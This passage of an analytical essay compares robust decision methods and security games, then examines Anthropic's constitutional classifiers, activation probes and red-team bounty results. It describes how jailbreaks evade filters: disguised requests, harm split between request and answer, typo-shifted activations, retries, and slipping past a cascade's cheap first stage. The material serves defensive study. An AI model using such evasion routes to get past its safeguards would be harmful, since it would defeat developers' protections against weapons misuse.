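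Ben-Haim accepts this consequence and uses it to distinguish his rule from minimax loss. Suppose the defender will tolerate 100,000 deaths and knows that any mixture of attacker types is possible. Neither defence can guarantee staying within that limit. Minimax loss still favours splitting, but Ben-Haim would defend B, which keeps deaths within the limit in at least some situations. He adds that, under certain mathematical conditions, any change that increases robustness also increases the probability of an acceptable outcome, even if nobody can calculate that probability.

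Ben-Haim's argument works best when missing the limit by a little is nearly as bad as missing it by a lot. That may be true of his own examples, which include a break-even return and a legal requirement. The argument is weaker for deaths, because the robustness figure doesn't measure how far the loss exceeds the limit. A defender who protects B to preserve the possibility of staying under 100,000 deaths may end up with 342,000 expected deaths, when splitting would have kept the number to 144,000.

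A more basic criticism of info-gap, chiefly from Moshe Sniedovich, is that it only explores the neighbourhood of a best guess. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* gives essentially the same formula, so the dispute is over what it measures. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) illustrates the problem with a large rectangle for everything that might be true, a shaded area where the decision works, and a circle around the estimate. Robustness is the radius of the largest such circle that stays inside the shaded area. A decision that works almost everywhere in the rectangle could therefore score badly because it fails at one point near the estimate, while another could score well despite failing almost everywhere outside its circle. This matters most under severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be far from the truth.

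Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local. The sets keep expanding, usually without limit, and the analyst never assumes the truth lies within a particular distance of the best guess. He agrees that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision, but says that using a guess as a starting point is not the same as believing it.

The reply shows that nobody has to fix the size of the set in advance. It doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the calculation stops at the nearest failure and doesn't measure how a decision performs beyond that point. The result can also depend heavily on the starting guess. If the defender of the two cities had first guessed that the attacker is fully informed, defending B would not have been the more robust choice at any tolerable loss. A defender who uses info-gap should therefore repeat the analysis from several starting points, particularly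 if his best guess is weak. Ben-Haim himself says that people using the method must still judge how much robustness is enough.

### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is a procedure rather than a formula. RAND is a US policy research organisation that does a lot of work for the government. Its researchers designed the method for deep uncertainty, when the people making a decision don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to results or how likely different events are. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

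1. The decision makers set out their goals, the options they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how each option performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions that separate success from failure.
4. The decision makers compare the options' strengths and weaknesses. They either choose one or go back to the start with an improved plan.

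Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis "backward", because the analyst starts with a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. They suggest asking what one would have to believe to choose option B over option A. The 77% threshold is the answer to such a question for the two cities.

RAND used the method in 2007 to study terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When the programme came up for renewal in 2007, one of the main questions was whether it saved or cost taxpayers money. That depended on how likely a large attack was and on whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners,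 and nobody could predict either with much confidence.

The researchers tested what would happen if estimates of attack likelihood from Risk Management Solutions, a company that sells risk information to insurers, were wrong. They also let the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay range from 0 to 100%. In all, they varied 17 assumptions in thousands of combinations. Whether the programme saved money depended most on two of them: the share that Congress would pay and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 2001. According to ProgramBusiness' *RAND Says TRIA Backstop Good for Insurance Marketplace Taxpayers*, the programme typically saved taxpayers money in conventional attacks below that size. More owners had insurance, so the government saved more on compensation than it spent on the programme.

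The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion. Lempert and colleagues explain that the two agencies could not represent uncertainty about what Congress would do, so they assumed it would pay uninsured owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption, they would have found that the programme saved money. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it identifies the assumption behind the disagreement, which a member of Congress could judge without understanding the model. Congress renewed the programme. RAND, assessing its own work, says the study contributed significantly to the debate.

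PropertyCasualty360's *Rand Study to Back TRIA Extension* (2007) quotes Lloyd Dixon, a RAND economist, as saying that the programme cost taxpayers less than letting it expire in 76% of the cases examined. That figure is a share of the cases, not the probability that the programme would save money. The researchers chose the range of each assumption, and a wider range for any of them could have changed the percentage.

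The study also found that the programme did little about the risks from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, according to interim results in *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007). Simply requiring insurers to cover those attacks would bring little benefit and could have significant unintended effects on insurance for conventional ones. The procedure calls for looking for a repair once a plan is found to fail, so the final study examined changes that could accompany the requirement. Insurance Journal (2007) describes two that improved the results, a firmer assurance that insurers would not have to pay for losses above the programme's $100 billion cap and a lower threshold for government support. Lempert called the combination "a robust strategy".

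Brown and Cox argue that federal insurance protects owners from the cost of an attack and so gives them less reason to make their buildings resilient, which could leave terrorists with more attractive targets. RAND's analysts vary the assumed likelihood of a large attack, which shows what happens if attacks are more common than expected. But even thousands of model runs don't show whether the programme itself makes attacks more common, unless someone builds that link into the model. The National Research Council's committee made the same objection to the DHS assessment.

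### Robustness instead of forecasting in national security

Popper, who helped develop the method, wants the whole US national security system to work more like this. He argues that forecasting fails when officials need it most, because they have many options, the systems involved are complicated and nobody can agree on the probabilities. Forecasters then tend to add detail. A model of Ukraine's harvest may look more reliable once it separates wheat from rye and buckwheat, but with each addition fewer people understand the model well enough to criticise it. Leaders may also feel more in control than they are, and so be less prepared for a surprise. Popper's examples of surprises include the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 2001 and the Arab Spring.

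He wants intelligence analysts to spend less effort predicting what will happen and more working out which developments could defeat a policy, how fragile the policy is, and how to make it less fragile. He calls a plan robust if it performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, and he compares plans using regret. A robust plan may not be the best in any single future, but he expects it to fail less badly when conditions are unfavorable.

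Popper's list of surprises is good evidence that forecasts miss important events. It supports his alternative less strongly, because the same analysts would have to draw up the range of plausible futures and could leave out the same surprises. Popper also acknowledges that no complete system of this kind exists in US national security, so his proposal has no track record. The approach has had narrower uses, such as choosing a mix of munitions in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016).

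Some quantitative evidence supports Popper's advice to make plans adaptive, though it comes from water supply planning. In an adaptive plan, officials state in advance which signs they will watch for and what they will do if they see them. Lempert and colleagues tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 simulated futures, and costs exceeded the agency's limit in nearly 120 of them. When the researchers kept the same early investments but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, that number fell to about 30. Further early investment in recycling and water storage reduced it to 25.

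A water agency can measure rainfall and demand, but an attacker may deliberately hide the signs that a defender's plan relies on, or act before anyone has time to respond. A company that plans to tighten an AI system's safeguards when abuse increases must therefore be able to detect the abuse, and it needs other safeguards to limit the harm until it can respond.

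## Do patrols and inspections do better with a model of the attacker or without one?

Police forces and coast guards rarely have enough people to guard everything, so they have to choose where to patrol. Researchers study this problem with security games, mathematical models in which a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. Some include a detailed model of how the attacker chooses, and others assume almost nothing about him.

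### Random patrols over two terminals

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol, which stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding. An attack on an unguarded terminal causes a loss of 60 at terminal A or 40 at terminal B. If the patrol always guards A, an attacker who has watched for a week will strike B, and the loss will be 40. Always guarding B is worse, because he will strike A and the loss will be 60.

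The defender does better by drawing lots each morning to choose which site to guard. If x is the probability of guarding A, an attack on A has an expected loss of 60(1 − x) and an attack on B has an expected loss of 40x. Both equal 24 when x is 60%. The attacker may know the percentages, but he doesn't know where the patrol will be today, so he can't push the expected loss above 24. As in Kerckhoffs's principle, the method can leak without harm as long as the key, here each day's result, stays secret until the patrol goes out.

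In these models, called Stackelberg games, the defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker observes them and responds. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have all used such games to plan patrols or assign staff. According to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million. Milind Tambe, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop them. The figure comes from cost-benefit studies, and attacks on airports are too rare for anyone to count how many the schedules have prevented.

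The 60% patrol needs no model of the attacker's aims, because the expected loss is 24 whichever terminal he picks. But a defender who knows those aims can do better. Suppose a successful attack is worth 60 to the attacker at B and only 30 at A, perhaps because B serves an airline he hates. The defender can then guard A on only 34% of days and B on the rest. The attacker expects 30 × 66% = 19.8 from attacking A and 60 × 34% = 20.4 from attacking B, so he goes to B, where the patrol usually is. The expected loss falls from 24 to 13.6. But if the defender has misjudged him and he attacks A, it rises to 39.6.

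### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua reject this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* because terrorists try to hide theirs. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes what she thinks the attacker wants and believes, using probabilities to express her uncertainty. A computer then draws thousands of possible attackers from this description and works out the best choice for each. The share who choose a particular attack becomes its probability.

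In their worked example, the Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The defender thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals on board and 80% of the time without them. She also thinks there are two classes of attacker. She gives an 80% probability that she faces a Class I attacker, who can analyse her decision as well as his own. She knows less about how a Class II attacker reasons, but believes he puts the chance that she will use marshals at about 75%.

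In 10,000 simulated draws, 84% of Class I attackers and 39% of Class II attackers chose to attempt a hijacking, so the overall probability of an attempt was 75%. On a scale where 100 is the best outcome, the defender's expected result was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

The inputs are invented, but they show how precise an estimate the decision requires. On the defender's own figures, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. She would make the same decision even if every attacker belonged to the less willing Class II.

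This method partly answers the National Research Council's objection to the DHS bioterrorism assessment. The analysis produces the probability of an attack. If the attacker can see the defences, the defender calculates a separate probability for each defence she might choose. But she still has to supply probabilities for the attacker's aims, and experts may know as little about his aims as about his actions.

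Predicting the attacker also leads to endless reasoning, because the defender has to consider what the attacker thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information. She then uses a deliberately uninformative probability distribution and checks whether the recommendation changes with it. If it does, she needs more information before she can rely on the result.

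### Ranges instead of probabilities

A defender who can't put probabilities on the attacker's aims may still be able to estimate the lowest and highest value each target could have for the attacker. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) assume that she knows only these ranges, which they argue are easier for experts to provide than full probability distributions.

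For each patrol plan, the method first works out which targets could be the attacker's best choice. It takes the attacker's lowest possible payoff at each target and finds the highest of these. A target whose highest possible payoff is below that amount can't be his best choice, so the defender ignores it. She then picks the plan with the best worst-case result over its remaining targets.

In the airport example, suppose terminal B is worth 60 to the attacker and terminal A is worth between 20 and 40. If the patrol guards A on 41% of days, the attacker can expect 24.6 from attacking B and at most 23.6 from attacking A. He will therefore choose B whatever A's value is within that range, and the expected loss is 16.4. The table compares this plan with three others. The last column shows the result if the range is wrong and A is worth 90 to the attacker.

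| Share of days guarding A | Loss if A is worth 30 to him | Loss if A is worth 40 | Loss if A is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (assumes A is worth 30) | 13.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| 41% (assumes 20 to 40) | 16.4 | 16.4 | 35.4 |
| 50% (minimax regret) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% (no model of his aims) | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Planning for the range adds little to the defender's loss when her best guess is right, and it protects her from a modest error that would nearly triple the loss under the 34% plan. It protects her much less when the true value lies outside the range.

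Other researchers apply minimax regret to security games, as covered in a survey by De Nittis and Trovò (2018), *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*. A defender who can't rule out any of the three attackers in the table minimizes her maximum regret by guarding each terminal on half the days. She then loses at most 6.4 compared with the best plan for the attacker she actually faces. That maximum is 11.4 for the 41% plan and 10.4 for the 60% plan.

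Ranges also made the calculation faster. The number of steps in Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm grows roughly with the square of the number of targets, while exact methods that use probability distributions over attacker types can become impractical as games grow. In their experiments, the algorithm was faster than earlier methods and found better plans, even for some problems in which the defender had a probability distribution.

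The method still assumes that the attacker studies the patrols and picks his best option, but a careless attacker might go to terminal A anyway. MATCH, an algorithm described by De Nittis and Trovò, handles such mistakes without predicting them. If the attacker deviates from his best choice, it limits the defender's extra loss to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. He can then do serious extra damage only by giving up a lot himself. This limit depends on the defender being right about how the attacker values each outcome.

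Shipping containers look much alike, so a port inspector has little reason to guess which one an attacker would choose. The port instead has to decide how many to open. Moffitt, Stranlund and Field studied this decision in *Inspections to Avert Terrorism*, using info-gap theory and treating the probability of an attack as unknown. More inspections always reduce the risk that a weapon gets through, but the researchers found that they may not keep increasing robustness, meaning the ability to still achieve a minimum expected result.

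The reason is that inspections cost money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed weapon would cause a loss of 1,000 and the port will accept a total expected loss of 100, including the cost of inspections. With no inspections, it can tolerate an attack probability of up to 10%. Opening half the containers costs 30 and raises that limit to 14%. Opening 90% costs 97, because delays add up, and lowers the limit to 3%. A port that cared only about stopping weapons would still open 90%.

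### Fitting a model to past attacks

Where attacks are common, defenders can estimate how attackers choose from what they have done before. The usual starting point is quantal response, a model in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes make mistakes:

probability of attacking target t = e^(λU(t)) ÷ the sum of e^(λU) over all targets

U(t) is the value of target t to the attacker, and λ measures how consistently he picks the most valuable target. If two targets are worth 2 and 1, he chooses the more valuable one 50% of the time when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 5. The Coast Guard's patrol planner used this type of model.

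A later version, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces U with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a patrol, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. Analysts choose the weights that best fit the recorded attacks. De Nittis and Trovò report that this weighted sum predicts choices more accurately than expected value does. The weights describe a whole population because there is too little data on any one person.

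Researchers tested these models on volunteers who played the attacker, including workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Patrols based on SUQR did better against them than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker or for the worst case. This is good evidence that a behavioural model can work better than a cautious plan, although the volunteers, unlike poachers, did not risk prison.

The same research also shows how a well-fitted model can be wrong. In a series of experiments, human players avoided the most heavily patrolled targets and went for those with moderate to very low coverage, but the fitted weights implied that heavy patrols attracted them. The revised model, SHARP, corrects this with a curve that represents how people misjudge probabilities. It also includes learning, because players tended to try similar targets after a success and avoid them after a failure. Defenders found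 these errors because they had several rounds of data to compare with the model.

The attacker's attitude to risk matters too. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models a defender and an attacker who face chance events that neither controls and who may differ in how much they dislike risk. In experiments with wildlife data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers in the model spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender had to move patrols in response. Accounting for risk preferences could also improve the defender's results. Even with a correct model of the attacker's aims, a defender can therefore patrol the wrong places by misjudging how much risk the attacker will accept.

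### Learning with no prior knowledge

A defender can also start with no model and adjust the patrols as attacks happen. *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) presents an algorithm for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims, how he chooses, or what each target is worth. The only restriction on the attacker is that he can't see the current round's patrol before he acts, though he may know every earlier one.

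The defender gives each target a score, starting at zero, and repeats these steps in every round:

1. With a small probability, she ignores the scores and picks at random from a list of patrols that between them cover every target. This gives her some information even about places that look unpromising.
2. Otherwise, she adds random noise to every score and patrols the combination of targets with the highest total.
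3. She sees what happened at the targets she visited, and nothing elsewhere. If a patrol met an attack, the reward is the difference between the result with a patrol and the result without one.
4. She divides that reward by the probability that she would have visited the target, and adds the result to its score. An attack caught at a place she visits one round in ten counts tenfold, to make up for those she probably missed there.

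The noise in the second step prevents an attacker who has reconstructed the scores from working out exactly where the next patrol will go. The probability in the fourth step has no simple formula, so the algorithm estimates it by repeating the random selection until it picks the target, up to a maximum number of repeats.

Xu and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, which here has a narrower meaning than in minimax regret. It is the difference between what the defender collects and what the best single patrol would have collected if she had used it in every round:

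R(T) = (the largest total reward any fixed patrol v would have earned over T rounds) − (the algorithm's expected total reward over T rounds)

They prove that R(T) grows no faster than √T, whatever the attacker does. Average regret per round is R(T)/T, so it is at most a constant times 1/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts this upper bound to about a tenth. With 100 targets, ten patrols and one attack per round, the bound is about 0.58 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100,000, on a scale where 1 is the most that stopping an attack can be worth.

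They also ran simulations with 100 targets, ten patrols and 1,000 rounds. The five simulated attackers ranged from one who chose at random to one who responded to the average of all past patrols. The algorithm's average regret fell against all five. An earlier version without the random exploration failed to settle against two of them.

The comparison with SUQR is more surprising, because the SUQR defender knew the attacker's payoffs and refitted her model to every past attack after each round. She did only slightly better than the algorithm with no prior knowledge against the random attacker and the quantal response attacker, and had no clear advantage against the other three. The algorithm did slightly better than she did against the attacker who responded to past patrols. Xu and colleagues plotted only one randomly generated game for each number of attacks, but they say other games showed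 the same general trend. The attackers were computer programs, so the result doesn't contradict SUQR's success with human players.

One serious limit of the guarantee, among others, is the number of rounds it needs. A ranger service may collect a thousand rounds of data over a few years, but a government can't wait for a thousand attacks on airliners to learn from.

Another limitation is that regret compares the algorithm with the best fixed patrol against the recorded attacks. An attacker who had faced that patrol every day would have gone elsewhere, so low regret doesn't mean that losses are low. Xu and colleagues also compare the algorithm with a defender who knows where the attacks will be and chooses the best patrol for each round. If the k patrols can cover any k of the n targets, they prove that the algorithm collects at least about k/n of that defender's total. With ten patrols and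 100 targets, this is about 10%, which a defender could also expect from patrolling at random.

The average can also hide a disastrous round. Because the payoffs are scaled to a fixed range, one terrible round adds at most 0.001 per attack to the average over 1,000 rounds. The theorem doesn't separately limit the loss in any single round, and it relies on early mistakes becoming unimportant later. That is reasonable for patrols against illegal fishing but not for inspections meant to find a nuclear weapon in a container.

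### Defending against history or against predictions

A security agency usually has some records of past attacks and some intelligence about the people planning the next one. In *Optimal Blends of History and Intelligence for Robust Antiterrorism Policy*, Latek, Mussavi Rizi and Alsheddi (2011) asked how much weight an agency should give each. They built a computer simulation based on the 1995 car bombing of the Vinnell Corporation's offices in Riyadh. In the simulation, a terrorist cell with limited skills and supplies chose among five targets, while a security agency divided its budget between fixed guards and mobile forces. The agency designed its defence against a mix of up to ten recent attacks and up to ten predicted ones, which it produced by simulating the cell's planning.

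At first the agency had too little information from either past attacks or predictions to do well. After roughly 250 to 500 simulated days, past attacks were enough to show which targets needed protection, but predictions were still unreliable, and sometimes harmful, because the cell kept acquiring new abilities. In the long run, the model of the attacker became more useful because the cell was changing less quickly, and the best mixture was five past attacks and ten predictions.

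The agency overestimated how well it would perform, whichever mixture it used. Its limited budget meant leaving some targets weakly defended, and the cell noticed and attacked them. The agency then moved its forces, and the cell looked for the next gap. This cycle continued even after the agency knew everything about the cell.

Hiding the defences didn't always help either. When the agency had a small budget, making its deployments harder for the cell to see lowered the proportion of attacks that succeeded but could raise the agency's total losses. Visible guards had been steering the cell away from valuable targets. When the cell could see the guards less clearly, more of its successes were at those targets, and most of its failures were at targets the agency cared little about. This supports the assumption in Stackelberg games that a defender can gain by letting the attacker see how she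 spreads her forces.

The simulation probably overstates how useful records of past attacks would be in practice. The cell could choose only from a fixed list of targets and methods, so after a few hundred days the records covered much of what it could do. The agency could not have learned from past attacks about a method that wasn't on the list. The payoffs also came from interviews with security experts about one case, so other agencies can't assume that the same mixture of five and ten would be best for them.

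### Poachers, terrorists and people who misuse AI

De Nittis and Trovò explain why wildlife protection became the main testing ground for models fitted to data. Poachers attack often, which produces data, and they spend less time watching patrols than terrorists do, so their habits matter more than their ability to find the perfect target. A bad prediction also does limited harm, because rangers who patrol the wrong valley for a month learn of the mistake from the snares and can change the model.

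In the airport example, the model-based plan of guarding terminal A on 41% of days lowers the defender's loss by 7.6 compared with the 60% plan if the attacker chooses B, and raises it by 11.4 if he chooses A. The defender should therefore use the model-based plan only if she is more than 60% sure that he will choose B. Rangers can check a judgement like that against last season's records, but an airport that has never been attacked has no such records, and a defender who expects at most one attack won't have a later chance to recover from a mistake. The case for the 60% plan is strongest in these situations and when attackers change faster than analysts can refit their models.

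Kim and colleagues propose applying security games to AI safety, including when companies test models before release. Reviewers can't test everything, so the developer would divide them among subject areas such as coding, medicine and law. It would favor areas where a failure would do more harm, but choose partly at random so that attackers couldn't predict the gaps. Kim and colleagues make similar proposals for checking training data that outsiders may have corrupted and for deciding which model should handle which task. The paper contains no experiments.

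The proposal fits some parts of the misuse problem better than others. A developer can list subject areas almost as easily as an airport can list its terminals, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems face a vast, open-ended range of tasks, with failures that may be subtle or delayed. Their plan uses the game to set how many reviewers work on each area, and the reviewers still have to find the jailbreaks themselves. A patrol schedule also works partly by making an attacker choose a less damaging target, but someone who wants a nerve agent is unlikely to switch to a less dangerous subject.

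Kim and colleagues say it remains difficult to learn a model of attackers from the limited records of jailbreaks and red teaming. The developer's data also vary by type of misuse. Attempts at spam or fraud may be frequent enough to resemble poaching, with many small harms and regular feedback. Serious attempts to build a weapon are rare, and a developer may not recognise them in its records.

Random checks have a further weakness online. A chatbot user whose request is blocked can often try again, whereas an attacker who meets an airport patrol probably can't. If a random check has a 60% chance of stopping each attempt, and the user faces no penalty for retrying, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 92%. Randomising protects an AI system only if an attacker who gets caught loses something, such as an account that he can't easily replace.

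## Can a filter recognise harmful content however the request is worded?

Random checks work badly against a chatbot user who can keep retrying, but filters can run on every exchange. Anthropic, for example, checks every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, along with any files and search results the models read. An attacker can still vary the wording, so the filter has to recognise the same content in a form that may be new to it. Anthropic has described two versions of its filters, called constitutional classifiers, in enough detail to show how well they can do this.

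### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first version:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden side includes purifying restricted chemicals.
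2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also give a model descriptions of known techniques and have it generate new attacks.
4. They train language models on all these examples, plus a large pool of harmless text, to score how harmful a text is.

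The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because the filter learns from it what not to block. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the filter on them.

The first version had an input filter for requests and an output filter for answers. After the model wrote each token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

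Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which they define as working on the vast majority of requests in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but an implementation error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

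The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A retrained version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

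### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate filters. Some attacks made the request look innocent to the input filter and the answer look innocent to the output filter, although anyone who read both could see the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes it.

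The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers took an ordinary input filter and gave it the whole exchange to read. Any improvement therefore came from what the filter could see, not from better guesses about attacks. (Part of it may also have come from size, since the old output filter was a smaller model.)

Reading everything with the larger model took about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so the researchers added a filter in front that uses less. This first filter reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which decides whether to block them. If the stronger filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about a third of a unit. About 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage, so the average is roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange.

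A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developers can make that stage very sensitive. Misses matter more, because the stronger filter checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. An attacker who fools the first filter therefore never faces the stronger one.

### Probes on the model's activations

The final 2026 system has an even cheaper first stage. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

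p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developers fit W and b to labelled exchanges. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

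A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text, so in training the researchers average the raw score over the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = (1/M) × the sum of [W · ψ(t − k) + b] for k = 0 to M − 1

They found that averaging over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −4 each. Without smoothing, the probe would give that token a probability of over 99.9% and stop the answer. With smoothing, the average score is −3.1, which gives a probability of about 4%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

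Training raises another difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. The researchers therefore weight the training error at each token:

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens

The setting τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Tokens the probe scores as harmless get very little weight, so training doesn't push the probe to score an innocent opening as harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

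In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger filter. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the filter's at 0.45. It uses about 3.5% as much computing as the older pair of filters. Combining a probe with a filter also worked better than combining two filters, because the probe and the filter tended to make different mistakes.

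Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. However, *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors shift the internal activations that probes read, even when the model still interprets the request correctly. The shift is large at the misspelt token and fades quickly afterwards, so averaging over 16 tokens should help, though perhaps less if errors occur throughout a message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, reports that probes complement other filters, but that both probes and language-model filters still struggle with inputs that differ from their training data. Attackers deliberately try to create such inputs.

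### What the red teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four systems. They classed a vulnerability as "high-risk" if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about CBRN weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The last column shows the number of attacks that did this for all eight questions.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
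|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rates fall as the systems improve, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier and the separate filters were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still look at least this much better about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final system. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and luck would produce an advantage that large over the separate filters less than 5% of the time. Reading both sides of the conversation therefore probably helps, but the data can't show which of the newer systems is the most secure.

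Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two-stage and final systems. It gave participants free access instead of credits, showed them sample questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. Better information and larger rewards should make attacks more likely to succeed. Free access could lower the rate per query even if the filter stayed the same, because participants who don't have to spend credits may send more queries for each idea they try.

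The most important caveat, given in a footnote, is that expert red teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent it 569,000 queries without finding one. Testing of the final system found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, which is the same kind of evidence from fewer queries.

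That record also depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. The paper's introduction describes one more loosely, as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one serious vulnerability in the final system yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it arguably meets that description.

A later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), reports a much worse result. It tested jailbreaks on three Anthropic models, using 25 harmful biology prompts and Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. One attack got between 92% and 100% of the exchanges past the classifier. That figure could include exchanges in which the model itself refused, and 25 prompts is a small set.

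Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stronger filters in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by the end of that month. By then, however, the model had been public for only a few days, because Anthropic suspended access on 12 June after a US government order.

### Does disguising a request spoil the answer?

A disguised request that gets past a filter may still get a worse answer, because the model has to interpret the request and perhaps disguise its answer too. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had worked against the older filters. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

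Lower accuracy matters most to the non-experts Sharma and colleagues worry about, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. If a procedure has ten steps and errors are independent, a 95% chance of getting each step right gives about a 60% chance of getting them all right. A 70% chance per step gives about 3%.

But the two attacks differ by almost 17 percentage points in how much they reduce the model's ability, and an attacker can choose the less damaging one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably develop disguises that preserve more of that ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that this has happened, because the attack that most often got past the classifier reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. Defenders therefore can't assume that a new disguise will make the model much less capable.

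### How much does the filter still depend on guesses?

The written rules don't depend on the attacker's strategy. They forbid help with purifying a restricted chemical whether the user asks in English, in French or as part of a story. But developers generate many of the training examples from known jailbreak techniques, so these do depend on predicting the attacker's strategy. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, a method they guessed attackers would use.

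The guesses may matter less than they seem to, because a filter trained on the same content in a hundred forms may learn to recognise that content in forms it was not trained on. The 95% result supports this, since it came from attempts that the developers had kept out of the training data. The attacks that defeated the separate filters are evidence that this ability is limited.

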